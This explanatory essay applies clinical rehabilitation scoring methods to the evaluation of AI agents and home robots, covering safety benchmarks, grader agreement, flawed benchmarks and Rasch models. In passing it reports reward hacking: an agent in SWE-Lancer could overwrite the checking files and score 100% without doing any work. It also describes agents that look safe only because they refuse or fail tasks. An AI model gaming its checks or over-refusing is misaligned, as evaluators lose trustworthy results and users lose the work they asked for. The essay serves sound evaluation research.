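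Some of these models already have successors. GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced GPT-6 Astra, which caused harm in 39.2% of its attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has replaced Kimi K3. But Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are still among the strongest public models, so the problem isn't limited to old ones.

### Agents that are safe because they do nothing

An agent that refused every instruction would never cause harm in these scenes. To detect such agents, Chang and colleagues added 12 safe control scenes, which require the same kinds of action with nothing at risk, such as closing a microwave when no cat is there.

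| Agent | Harm in hazardous scenes | Safe scenes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Qwen3-VL-235B did by far the least harm of the four agents because it was bad at the tasks. It refused only 3.3% of the hazardous instructions. The differences between the other three on the safe scenes are less certain, because each agent made only 36 attempts.

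A robot that does little harm because it is clumsy can become more harmful as its skills improve. After extra training on harmless tasks, a robot-control model called π0.5 completed 38.9% of the safe scenes, up from 19.4%, but its rate of harm also rose, from 19.0% to 34.6%. A manufacturer that improves a robot's skills therefore needs to repeat the safety test, even if the earlier version passed.

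Counting only the hazards an agent encounters doesn't solve the problem either. In IS-Bench, one small model that was told which conditions to meet satisfied 100% of those that applied before a risky step. But it completed fewer than 2% of the tasks, so it rarely got far enough to face a hazard.

A control scene can remove the hazard, or keep the hazard and change the action. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. In its example, a power strip lies below a plant on a windowsill, so watering the plant is risky. Watering the plant is fine if the power strip is gone, and moving the power strip out of the way is fine too. An agent that stops whenever it sees a power strip would pass with the first kind of control and fail with the second. Testers of a kitchen robot especially need the second kind, because a robot that refuses to work near a lit hob can't make tea.

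*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 safety tests and found that many scored safety alone, with no measure of useful work. The researchers also ran twelve models on four of the tests and found no sign that the rankings agreed (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). Perfect agreement was unlikely because the four tests covered different kinds of risk, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent that ranks well for one kind of risk will rank well for another.

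### How bad it could have been

The PASS safety score depends mainly on what the therapist had to do rather than on how serious the danger was. A therapist would record a 1 whether they had to catch a cup at the edge of the table or turn off a flame.

Other fields grade the danger itself. Northeastern University's *Determining severity on unsafe observations* (2014), a guide for construction sites, combines the likelihood of an accident with the injury it would probably cause. If a worker puts up scaffolding every day, 20 feet above the ground and without fall protection, the guide grades the danger as "life-threatening" even though nobody has fallen.

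The UK Ministry of Defence's *Perceived Severity*, guidance for people reporting air safety incidents, grades severity by the barriers that remained between the event and a death or serious injury. Severity is high if few or no barriers remained and the outcome depended on chance, medium if the remaining barriers were weak, and low if they seemed adequate. People reporting an incident must make no allowance for luck, and should give a higher grade if the same thing could easily have happened at a worse moment, such as another phase of the flight.

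That rule would suit tests of AI agents. In the invented tea attempt, the observer was the barrier that prevented a fire, but the robot's owner won't have an observer. It was also luck that no tea towel was hanging beside the hob. Under the Ministry's rule, a tester should grade the lapse as high, because towels beside hobs are common and the owner may be out. Leaving the cup at the edge of the table would be graded low unless the cup held boiling water and a child was nearby.

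Evaluators should count near misses separately. *Establishing Healthcare Worker Performance and Safety in Providing Critical Care for Patients*, a study in a simulated Ebola unit, defined three kinds of safety event: minor breaches, which included tears in protective clothing; major breaches, which included needle-stick injuries; and near misses, which included putting the cap back on a needle. The researchers scored the procedures separately from these events and considered a score satisfactory if more than 80% of the steps were completed correctly. The hypothetical robot, which completed seven of eight steps, would have passed on that measure, and only the count of safety events would have shown its mistake with the hob.

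For an AI agent, a near miss could be any hazard that the agent creates and then removes before it causes harm, which corresponds roughly to a 2 on the PASS scale. Near misses should be more frequent than accidents, so evaluators can find a problem after fewer attempts. But the definition needs limits, because normal cooking also creates hazards. A lit burner under a kettle is normal, but one left empty for more than 30 seconds might count. Picking up a jar and putting it back would be a near miss if the jar held drain cleaner, but not if it held salt.

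### Whether one lapse should fail the whole attempt

In the invented tea attempt, the robot met the goal but left a hazard behind and needed the observer to intervene. Some scoring rules would penalize this attempt more than others.

| Scoring rule | Result for the invented attempt |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Pass |
| Steps accomplished | 87.5% |
| Average PASS safety score over the eight steps | 2.75 out of 3 |
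| Lowest PASS safety score for any step | 1 out of 3 |
| IS-Bench | A success, but not a safe success |

PASS uses the lowest score for safety but the average for independence. This makes sense because a person who needs a little help with one step can often manage the rest, but seven safe steps don't make up for one that starts a fire. Averaging safety with the quality of the result is even worse, because a robot that scored 100% for its tea and 33% for safety would get 67%, the same as a robot that took no risks but scored 33% for its tea.

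IS-Bench is as strict as PASS, since one unmet condition prevents a safe success, but it counts a dirty plate the same as a lit stove. A better rule would be strict but also grade lapses by severity. Any lapse graded high would fail the attempt on safety, and testers would count the lesser ones separately. They should still publish the ordinary success rate beside the safety result, so that the manufacturer can see that the robot makes good tea and only its use of the hob needs fixing.

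This rule can be unfair to agents that do long tasks. An agent that is safe on 98% of steps would get through 85% of eight-step tasks without a lapse, but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. The share of risky steps handled safely is a fairer way to compare agents on tasks of different lengths. But the owner's risk grows with the amount of work the robot does. A robot that leaves the hob on once in every hundred cups, and is otherwise safe, has an average PASS safety score of 2.98 out of 3. At three cups a day, it will leave the hob on about eleven times a year.

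## Checking the people and programs that score

A robot that leaves the hob on once in every hundred times it makes a hot drink will appear perfectly safe if the scorer misses that one mistake. To check for scoring errors, developers of clinical tests have two people score the same patients independently and publish how closely they agree. In tests of AI agents, the scorer is usually a program or a language model, which also needs checking.

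### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which two scorers agree, but it can be misleading when nearly all the decisions are the same. Suppose two people score a robot's 100 attempts to make tea. Each records that the robot left the hob on in ten attempts, but only five of those are the same attempts. The scorers agree on 90% of the attempts, mostly because neither recorded the problem in 85 of them. They agree on only five of the 15 attempts in which at least one of them recorded it.

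Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If each scorer had picked ten attempts at random, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Perfect agreement would be 18 percentage points higher than that, and these scorers' agreement was eight points higher, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Weighted kappa is for scores that have an order, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. If one scorer credits the robot with seven steps and the other with six, kappa falls less than if the other had credited it with two.

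The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as the EFPT's total out of 100. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested, rather than from the scorers or random error. The same two scorers would get a lower figure with patients of similar ability, because real differences would account for less of the variation.

### How well clinical scorers agree

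To check the NAT, Schwartz and colleagues had a relatively inexperienced clinician score 20 patients live while an experienced coder scored them from video. For the steps accomplished, the median weighted kappa across the three tasks was 0.98, and the lowest was 0.95. Agreement on whether a patient had made a particular error ranged from 70% (disagreement about six of the 20 patients) to 100%, with a median of 98%. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so for rare errors some of the agreement may only mean that both scorers usually had nothing to record.

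Conti, Sterr and colleagues (2015) report in *Diversity of approaches in assessment of executive functions in stroke* that the total EFPT score had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 in the earlier study of stroke patients and healthy adults. The correlation was 0.94 for cooking, 0.89 for paying bills, 0.87 for medicines and 0.79 for the telephone, so a telephone score on its own is less reliable than the total. The wide range of ability among the participants may have raised these figures.

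Publishing several measures of agreement is safer than publishing only one. In *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients*, a physical therapist and a physician watched videos of 50 people and scored them on a test of movement. The researchers calculated intraclass correlations for the total scores, and percentage agreement and weighted kappa for the individual items.

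The NAT's scorers probably agree so well partly because the manual settles many borderline cases in advance. Leaving a gap of more than 25 mm in the foil around the sandwich is an error. Putting a handful of pencils in the wrong bag counts as one error, regardless of the number of pencils. Trying the lid on an empty flask is an error only if the person lets go of the lid. A rule for the invented tea robot could be as specific, for example by limiting how long a burner may stay lit with nothing on it.

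### Eight hours of practice or a five-day course

According to Schwartz and colleagues, people can learn to score the NAT reliably with about eight hours of supervised practice, and they don't need a certificate. Scoring the AMPS required much more training before its supplier withdrew the test. RCOT, the British professional body for occupational therapists, describes a five-day course in which trainees scored people on video and in person. Each trainee then had to observe ten more people and submit the scores for calibration, which measured how severely the trainee scored and whether they were consistent.

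The difference makes sense because an NAT scorer mostly records whether listed actions happened, while an AMPS rater had to judge the quality of 36 skills on a four-point scale. AI testers have the same choice between writing narrow rules that almost any scorer can apply and asking for broader judgements, which means spending more effort checking the scorer.

Software can correct for a rater who is always a little harsh, as the AMPS software did, but not for one who is harsh on some days and lenient on others. An automatic grader therefore needs testing for both severity and inconsistency.

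### People and models labelling agents' errors

In Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, described earlier, two people independently labelled each of the 1,184 failed attempts. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, but both worked from the same draft written by Claude Opus 4.6. If the draft contained a plausible mistake, both could have accepted it and still agreed. Having people label a sample without the draft would show how much it influenced the labels.

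Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, compared a model's labels for 42 failed attempts by agents with the labels two people gave separately. AlphaDiana is a system for testing agents, mostly on questions with checkable answers. For each attempt, the model (GPT-5.6-sol) and the two people answered 17 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had repeated itself without making progress. That gave 714 decisions to compare.

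| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 86.8% | 0.47 |
| The model and each person, averaged | 88.0% | 0.54 |

The kappas are modest because most of the answers were "no", which makes agreement by chance likely. Based on the model's figures, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model and the people agreed about 88% of the time, which is 14 of the 26 percentage points possible above chance.

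The model agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard for a scorer when two people disagree this much. How well the model did also depends on which person is treated as correct, because it marked 75% of the errors that one annotator had marked but only 55% of the other's. Zhou and colleagues had written detailed definitions for all 17 questions, so detailed rules don't guarantee agreement when scorers have to judge things like whether an agent settled on an answer too early.

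The researchers also found mistakes in the original scores when they read the attempts closely. They started with 60 attempts recorded as failures and excluded six because the agent's answer was correct or equivalent to the correct one.

### Programs that are wrong every time

A simple checking program gives the same attempt the same score every time, so it would agree perfectly with a copy of itself (a kappa of 1) even if every score were wrong. Testers therefore have to compare its scores with another source.

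*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed grading, so a pass did not reliably show that the agent had done the task. Seven, not necessarily the same ones, had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without having the tested ability or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how their developers reported results.

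One of the ten was τ-bench, the customer-service test. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. This fault made agents look better than they were, whereas most of the faults Kirgis and colleagues had found in the same test made them look worse.

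In SWE-Lancer, a test of programming work, an agent could overwrite the files used to check its work and score 100% without completing any tasks. OSWorld, a test of computer use, scored one agent 28 percentage points too low on its 46 browser tasks because websites had changed since the test's release, which broke 13 of the tasks.

A test of making tea could easily have the same flaw as τ-bench. A robot that never moved would pass if the program checked only that the hob was off and there was no salt in the cup.

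Some developers now use Zhu and colleagues' checklist. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates the scores on data hidden from the agent being tested. Another agent reads each trajectory for signs of cheating, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

A grader can also fail good work. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested graders on an agent's responses to 153 data-analysis questions with numerical answers. A person read every transcript and found that the agent had answered 72 correctly.

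| Grader | Correct answers recognised | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 of 72 | 12% |
| Program that looks for the part of the output most relevant to the question | 62 of 72 | 41% |
| Language model that reads the whole output | 70 of 72 | 46% |
| Person | 72 of 72 | 47% |

None of the graders passed a wrong answer, so the differences came only from correct answers they failed to accept. One weakness of the comparison is that a single person labelled the answers and could see the automatic grades while doing so. Numerical answers are also much easier to check than the safety of a kitchen.

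### HelpMeOut: spotting errors as they happen

In *HelpMeOut*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI programs can watch a person do a household task and notice each error as it happens. They were working toward a robot that could help people with cognitive impairments.

The benchmark has 20,000 simulated episodes, 12,000 with errors and 8,000 without, based on 50 everyday tasks. Software plans a correct way to do the task, then edits the plan to introduce errors of nine types drawn largely from the NAT and its predecessor. The researchers set the frequency of each type to approximate the rates reported for patients with stroke, brain injury or dementia.

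An episode is a written list of actions, such as picking up a spoon or opening a cupboard. The program receives the name of the task, the objects in the room and the actions so far, but not a list of the steps the task requires. After each new action, it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred and reports which types of error have occurred so far.

Wang and colleagues had 12 language models and a group of human annotators judge the same 60 episodes, half of which contained errors. They tested one of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. This table shows the results for the humans and five of the models.

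| Observer | Telling episodes with errors from correct ones | First alarm at the right step | No alarm | False alarms in correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.97 | 73% | 12% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.72 | 12% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 42% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 0.63 | 46% | 15% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 42% | 8% | 77% |

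The first column of figures is the probability that the observer rates a random episode with an error as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The timing figures cover the 26 episodes in which an error occurred before the task ended. The remaining alarms came too early or too late.

GPT-5.5 did about as well with medium effort as with low. The other models were Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash never raised an alarm, so it had no false alarms and missed every error. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed few errors but raised false alarms in 23 of the 30 correct episodes. Either of these two models would look excellent in a report that gave only the measure it did well on.

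The researchers also tested programs built for the job on a larger set of 500 episodes. The best of those trained on the benchmark's own episodes was good at detecting steps done in the wrong order, but it raised no alarm in 87% of the episodes in which the person used the wrong object, so it would probably miss someone putting salt in the tea. Another program compared the person's actions with an efficient plan and raised alarms in 62% of correct episodes, because people often do a task correctly but not in the most efficient way.

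These results have several limits:

- The episodes are lists of actions, so the models didn't have to recognise anything on video. They also couldn't see a person hesitate or fumble, which might have helped them.
- Software generated the errors. Two clinical experts reviewed 24 episodes without seeing the labels and judged 10 of the 12 inserted errors plausible, but Wang and colleagues have not tested the benchmark on recordings of patients.
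- With 60 episodes, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. One false alarm changes a model's rate by more than three percentage points.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

### What HelpMeOut implies for scoring agents

The language models in HelpMeOut had to decide after each action, knowing only the name of the task. A grader scoring an AI agent's finished attempt usually has the whole trajectory and the list of requirements, and it can reread both. HelpMeOut therefore doesn't show that language models are bad at scoring finished attempts.

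The models' task was most like a grader's at the end of an episode, when they had seen every action and had to judge whether the person had left out a step. None did this well, but only four of the 60 episodes ended with such an omission, and the models had to infer which steps were necessary.

The results are more relevant to live supervision, such as an AI observer that decides when to stop a home robot. Zhao and colleagues tested such supervision more directly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of coding agents' attempts and judge whether each attempt was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the attempts that were past recovery. When the researchers also gave it the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. An automatic observer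 should therefore have a list of required steps, as an NAT scorer does.

The timing rule in HelpMeOut would also need to change for safety. The benchmark counts a missing step as an error only when the person says the task is finished, because they might still do it. Under that rule, an observer that mentioned the hob only after the invented robot had served the tea would count as on time.

### Calibrating an automatic grader

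The AMPS calibrated each rater before relying on their scores. Testers could do something similar with a grading program or language model:

1. **Check the rules with people.** Two people score a sample of attempts independently, without a model's draft. If they often disagree, the testers rewrite the rules before asking a model to apply them.
2. **Add attempts with known answers.** These should include an agent that does nothing, one that cheats, one that succeeds by an unusual route, and some with deliberate errors. For the tea robot, the testers could take successful simulated attempts and edit them so that the hob stays on.
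3. **Compare the grader with the known answers and the people's scores.** The attempts should be ones that nobody used to develop the grader. The testers publish missed errors and false alarms for each type of error, along with percentage agreement and kappa.
4. **Score the same attempts again.** A language model may give a different answer the second time. Testers can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the agent's name.
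5. **Repeat the check after any change.** A new grading model, a reworded instruction or a new kind of agent can all change the results.

The second step matters most for rare errors. If a grader makes no mistakes in a set of test cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of cases. To show that a grader misses fewer than 5% of the hobs left on, testers need more than 60 attempts with that error, and the grader has to catch them all. If the hob is left on once in every hundred attempts, they would have to watch more than 6,000 ordinary attempts to find that many.

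Even a good grader's alarms need checking when the error is rare. Suppose a grader catches every attempt in which a robot leaves the hob on, but also raises a false alarm in 5% of safe attempts. If the robot leaves the hob on in ten of 1,000 attempts, the grader will raise about 60 alarms, of which only ten are real. A tester who trusted them all would report an error rate of 6% instead of 1%. Having a person check the 60 alarms would correct the figure and take far less time than checking all 1,000 attempts.

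## Putting different tasks and scorers on one scale

Suppose one therapist watches a man fold laundry while another watches a woman make vegetable soup, and both people get mostly threes on a scale of 1 to 4. They may not be equally able, because making soup is harder than folding laundry and one therapist may be stricter than the other. The same problem arises when testers compare the success rates of two AI agents that did different tasks and had different graders.

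A scorer's strictness can greatly affect a candidate's result. Linacre (1993), in *Therapeutic Measurement*, describes an examination in which raters' severity varied about half as widely as candidates' performance. After a correction for severity, some candidates failed despite having the same raw score as the best candidate. But each rater tended to be equally strict with everyone, and software can correct for such consistent differences.

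### How the AMPS corrects for tasks and raters

People taking the AMPS choose their own tasks, but the therapist rates the same 16 motor skills and 20 process skills each time, so two tasks produce 72 ratings. For example, "lifts" is rated both when someone lifts a vacuum cleaner to clean and when someone lifts a towel while showering. *HIV and disability* (Merritt, Gahagan and Kottorp, 2013) gives the ratings as 4 for competent, 3 for questionable, 2 for ineffective and 1 for markedly deficient.

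The AMPS software analyses the ratings with a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that systematically affects the rating. The AMPS has four: the person, the skill, the task and the rater. The software runs the analysis once for the motor skills and once for the process skills, using this formula:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − T − C − F_k

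P_k is the probability of rating k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the rating just below it. The logarithm is natural, and every term on the right is in logits. The values in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | The person's ability | 1.0 |
| D | The difficulty of the skill | 0.2 |
| T | The challenge of the task | 0.3 |
| C | The severity of the rater | 0.5 (severe) or −0.5 (lenient) |
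| F_k | How hard it is to get rating k instead of the one just below | 0 |

When the choice is between a 3 and a 2, the right-hand side for the severe rater is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0 = 0. A logarithm of zero means even odds, so the person has a 50% chance of getting the 3. For the lenient rater, the sum is 1.0, so the odds are 2.72 to 1 and the same performance has a 73% chance of getting the 3.

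Because F_k has its own value at each step, the model allows getting from 1 to 2 to be easier or harder than getting from 3 to 4. Adding up EFPT scores treats the steps as equal. One extra logit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%, so a real improvement in an already able person or agent may barely change the success rate.

### Tea in an easy kitchen and a hard one

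The AMPS formula has no term for the kitchen, so any effect of the setting counts as part of the person's ability. This matters for the frail adults described earlier, many of whom had different results at home and in a clinic. Someone testing a robot could avoid the problem by treating making tea in an easy kitchen and making tea in a hard kitchen as two tasks, each with its own T.

In this invented example, two robots make tea and a scorer rates how well each one finds the sugar (D = 0.2, F = 0).

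| Robot | Ability (B) | Kitchen (T) | Scorer (C) | Sum | Chance of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | Easy (−0.5) | Lenient (−0.5) | 1.3 | 79% |
| Y | 1.5 | Hard (0.8) | Severe (0.5) | 0 | 50% |

Robot X looks better, although Robot Y is one logit more able. In the hard kitchen with the severe scorer, Robot X would get the higher rating only 27% of the time.

In practice, a tester sees only the ratings and has to estimate people's abilities from them. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the software adjusts the values for people, items and raters until the total scores they predict match the observed totals. It uses only the ratings that exist, so nobody has to do every task.

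The method needs some overlap. If Robot X works only in the easy kitchen and Robot Y only in the hard one, we can't calculate how much of the difference in their scores comes from the robots and how much from the kitchens. The AMPS creates overlap by having each person do at least two tasks and having trainee raters score some of the same cases. Robot testers could run both robots in both kitchens and have both scorers watch recordings of the same attempts.

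### Evidence that the scale holds

A correction for difficulty works only if the order of difficulty is much the same for everyone. Gantschnig, Page and Fisher (2012), in *Cross-regional validity of the Assessment of Motor and Process Skills*, checked this by comparing 1,346 people from five central European countries with 144,143 people from the rest of Europe, North America, Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

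Skills on the AMPS differ a great deal in difficulty. Finding objects is at about −0.55 logits, and noticing and responding to what is happening is at 0.58, where a higher number means a harder skill. So for the same person, task and rater, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings are about three times as high for finding objects. If the order of difficulty were the same for robots as for people, a tester would expect more robots to forget about the hob than to have trouble finding the sugar.

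Only one of the 36 skills, "aligns", differed in difficulty between regions by more than the researchers' threshold of 0.55 logits. It involves not leaning on things for support, and it seemed easier in middle Europe, partly because eight of the 117 raters there gave unusually high ratings for it. The difference hardly affected people's ability measures, none of which changed by more than 0.09 logits when Gantschnig and colleagues recalculated them using each region's own skill difficulties.

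The sample was very large but selective. The researchers excluded about 5% of the database because of scoring errors, and most of the records came from therapists who were having their own scoring checked at the time. One of the three researchers, Anne Fisher, had developed the test.

Researchers also check whether each person's ratings follow the pattern the model predicts. Someone who does well on hard skills and badly on easy ones doesn't fit. Merritt and colleagues examined the records of 137 people with HIV and counted a person as fitting only if their ratings were at most 40% more erratic than predicted and any excess was small enough to be due to chance. On each scale, 92% of people fitted, slightly below the 95% that researchers usually want. Fewer than 1% of individual ratings were far from what the model predicted.

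*HIP Fracture REhabilitation Program for older adults with hip fracture (HIP-REP)* (Røpke, Morville and colleagues, 2022) used a criterion under which a change of about 0.3 logits is large enough to matter in practice. A change of that size would raise a 50% chance of the higher rating to 57%. The gap between the severe and lenient raters in the worked example is more than three times as large, so switching raters without correcting for their severity could easily look like a recovery or a relapse.

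### What AI testers can still borrow

Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's and OT Potential's web pages on the *Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS)* are out of date because they still present certification as available. The supplier withdrew the test in 2023, closing it to new users, and Diakonhjemmet, a Norwegian hospital, confirmed in December 2025 that this applies in every country. Therapists who obtained a permanent licence in time may still use the test.

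The statistical model is still public, though, and people have already used it to build a similar test for computer work.

In *Development and Rasch analysis of the Assessment of Computer-Related Skills*, Fischl and Fisher (2007) adapted many of the AMPS skills to actions such as locating and moving things on a screen. They watched 32 healthy adults each do two or three computer tasks, drawn from eight kinds. The order of difficulty made sense, with sending an email the easiest task and statistical analysis the hardest. Of the 32 people, 30 fitted the Rasch model.

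The new test was too easy for these daily computer users. Their average ability was 2.53 logits above the average difficulty, and the measures were least precise for the most able people. A test for strong AI agents would have the same weakness unless it included harder tasks. One researcher scored everyone, so the study couldn't separate how strictly she scored from how hard the test was.

### Rasch models of AI agents

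Researchers have begun to apply Rasch models to AI agents. These models are part of item response theory, a family of methods that estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of test items together. Most of this work uses pass-or-fail results from programming tests. With one grader and two possible results, the formula simplifies, and the log of the odds of success equals the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty (B − D).

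*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that even this simple model captures much of the pattern in agents' results. For a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the model gave the successful one a higher chance of success 93.7% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because it was measured on results used to fit the model. The researchers also warn that the difficulty value may partly reflect other things, such as how strict the grader is or how familiar the agents are with the task.

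*Corral*, a test for AI agents that do scientific work, comes closer to the AMPS. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports fitting the model to subtasks instead of whole tasks and giving each agent a separate profile for each environment. A similar analysis of the invented tea robot would use its eight steps.

### Separating a model from its software

A language model needs a scaffold to act, meaning the surrounding software that gives it tools, instructions and further tries after a failure. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treated an agent's ability as the sum of one value for the model and another for the scaffold. This let them combine results from four programming benchmarks and predict how a model would do in a scaffold it had never used.

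In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether an agent's ability is the sum of separate contributions from its model and its scaffold. The test used 166 sets of results from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix 500 real software bugs. Across all 166, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 38%, and specific pairings of model and scaffold for 9%.

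The first two figures are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, just as the robots had been tested only in their own kitchens. Bulut looked separately at 35 sets of results in which every model had run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had run at least two models. In these results, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. Because these results covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

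The pairings accounted for only 5% of the variation in this smaller group, but they can matter a lot to a buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold. GPT-4o got one of its worst there, 26%, but scored 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Both models are old, but if a manufacturer puts a new model into its tea robot, a tester still can't safely calculate the new score from earlier results for the parts.

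Bulut's predictions for untested pairings of models and scaffolds were useful but not impressive. When the model and scaffold had each appeared before, but never together, the average error was 7.4 percentage points. Averaging the same model's other results did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points.

### Rankings that survive when scores do not

Running a full agent benchmark is expensive, so Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether a small selection of tasks could replace it. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, the study compared how well the selection ranked agents with how well it predicted each agent's score on the full benchmark.

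With the best method of selecting tasks for each benchmark, the predicted rankings of agents correlated with the actual rankings at 0.90 to 0.96, even for new scaffolds and newer agents. In the worst of these conditions, the predictions still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

The predicted scores were much less accurate than the predicted rankings. The prediction explained 90% of the variation in full scores under the easiest conditions, 65% when the scaffold was new, and 54% when the researcher set aside a random fifth of the agents. On one test of web browsing, predictions for a new scaffold were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, yet the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90. A new scaffold can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order.

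Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Under a Rasch model, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task with a 50% chance of success is therefore about 25 times as informative as one with a 99% chance.

This is a sensible way to save money on a leaderboard, but a bad way to test safety. If robots turn off the hob in 99% of attempts, the rule would drop that task because nearly every robot passes it. The 1% of failures are of little use for finding the most able robot, but they matter a great deal when deciding whether to leave one alone in a kitchen. A ranking has a similar limitation, since the best of six robots may still start a fire.

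### Agents that fail easy steps and pass hard ones

A Rasch model assumes that one ability explains the results and that the order of difficulty is stable. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions for AI agents. In the humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the abacus, while the AI models hardly ever managed to put a dish in the dishwasher. Most people would find the dishwasher task easier than the abacus. That difference alone doesn't violate the Rasch model's assumptions, because robots can have their own order of difficulty, but the order has to be similar from one robot to the next.

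Results from LocoManiLab, the humanoid benchmark described earlier, suggest that it may not be. Under a Rasch model, moving to a new room should lower every robot's performance by about the same number of logits. On new tasks, the move lowered XR-1's performance by about 1.3 logits but DM0.5's by less than 0.1. XR-1 did better than DM0.5 in familiar rooms but worse in new ones, so a single ability value for each robot can't describe its performance in both settings. Only 11 tasks took place in new rooms, so the choice of tasks could partly explain the reversal.

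The evidence from software agents is more mixed. Ndzomga found that success on one task was only weakly related to success on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the benchmark. Weak correlations are partly to be expected because chance strongly affects pass-or-fail results. Two medium-difficulty tasks would correlate at only about 0.17 even if both depended on a single ability and agents varied in it by a typical one logit. The lowest figures still suggest that some benchmarks mix several abilities or contain a lot of noise.

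Bulut also tried a richer model in which some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others. It fitted the programming results better, but its ability estimates were almost identical to those from the Rasch model (correlation 0.995). One number per agent therefore seems to be enough to rank agents on programming. We shouldn't assume the same for housework, which combines seeing, moving, remembering and handling objects, especially since the AMPS itself uses two scales.

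Another problem is that few agents are available for calibration. The benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, except Terminal-Bench, had 13 to 38 agents each. Bulut cites other researchers' warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate each task's difficulty well. Extra copies of the same model don't solve this, because they share its strengths and weaknesses.

AI tests have many tasks and few test-takers, so they measure agents' ability much more precisely than tasks' difficulty. Bulut's ability estimates had a typical standard error of 0.14 logits, but two agents would still have to differ by about 0.4 logits before a tester could be confident that one was better. The clinical threshold of 0.3 logits would therefore be too small to tell them apart. That threshold is also based on what difference matters in a patient's life, and nobody has established an equivalent for agents.

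The calibration can also go out of date quickly. Ndzomga found that selected tasks became less useful over three and a half months as newer agents arrived, especially after a large jump in ability. Human kitchen skills don't change that fast. Developers can also train an agent on a particular task, which would make the task easier for that agent but not for others.

### What misfit would reveal

Rasch software reports misfit, which is how far results differ from the model's predictions. Suppose, in another invented example, that robots as able as the tea robot turn off the hob 95% of the time, but the tea robot leaves it on. The software squares the difference between the prediction and the result, then divides by the variation expected from chance. That gives 0.95² / (0.95 × 0.05) = 19, compared with an expected average of about 1.

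One such surprise could be bad luck, since a robot like this would leave the hob on once in 20 attempts. But it would leave the hob on five times out of five by chance only about once in three million. If that happened, the tester would know that the robot has a specific problem with hobs that doesn't show up in its overall ability.

Misfit in other parts of the test would point to different causes:

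- **An agent** that passes hard tasks and fails easy ones may have seen the hard ones during training.
- **A task** that weak agents pass and strong agents fail may have a faulty grader or an ambiguous instruction.
- **A scorer** whose ratings don't fit may be applying the rules inconsistently.

The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks should stand out in such an analysis, because it would pass every task that needed no change to the database and fail every other task, however easy.

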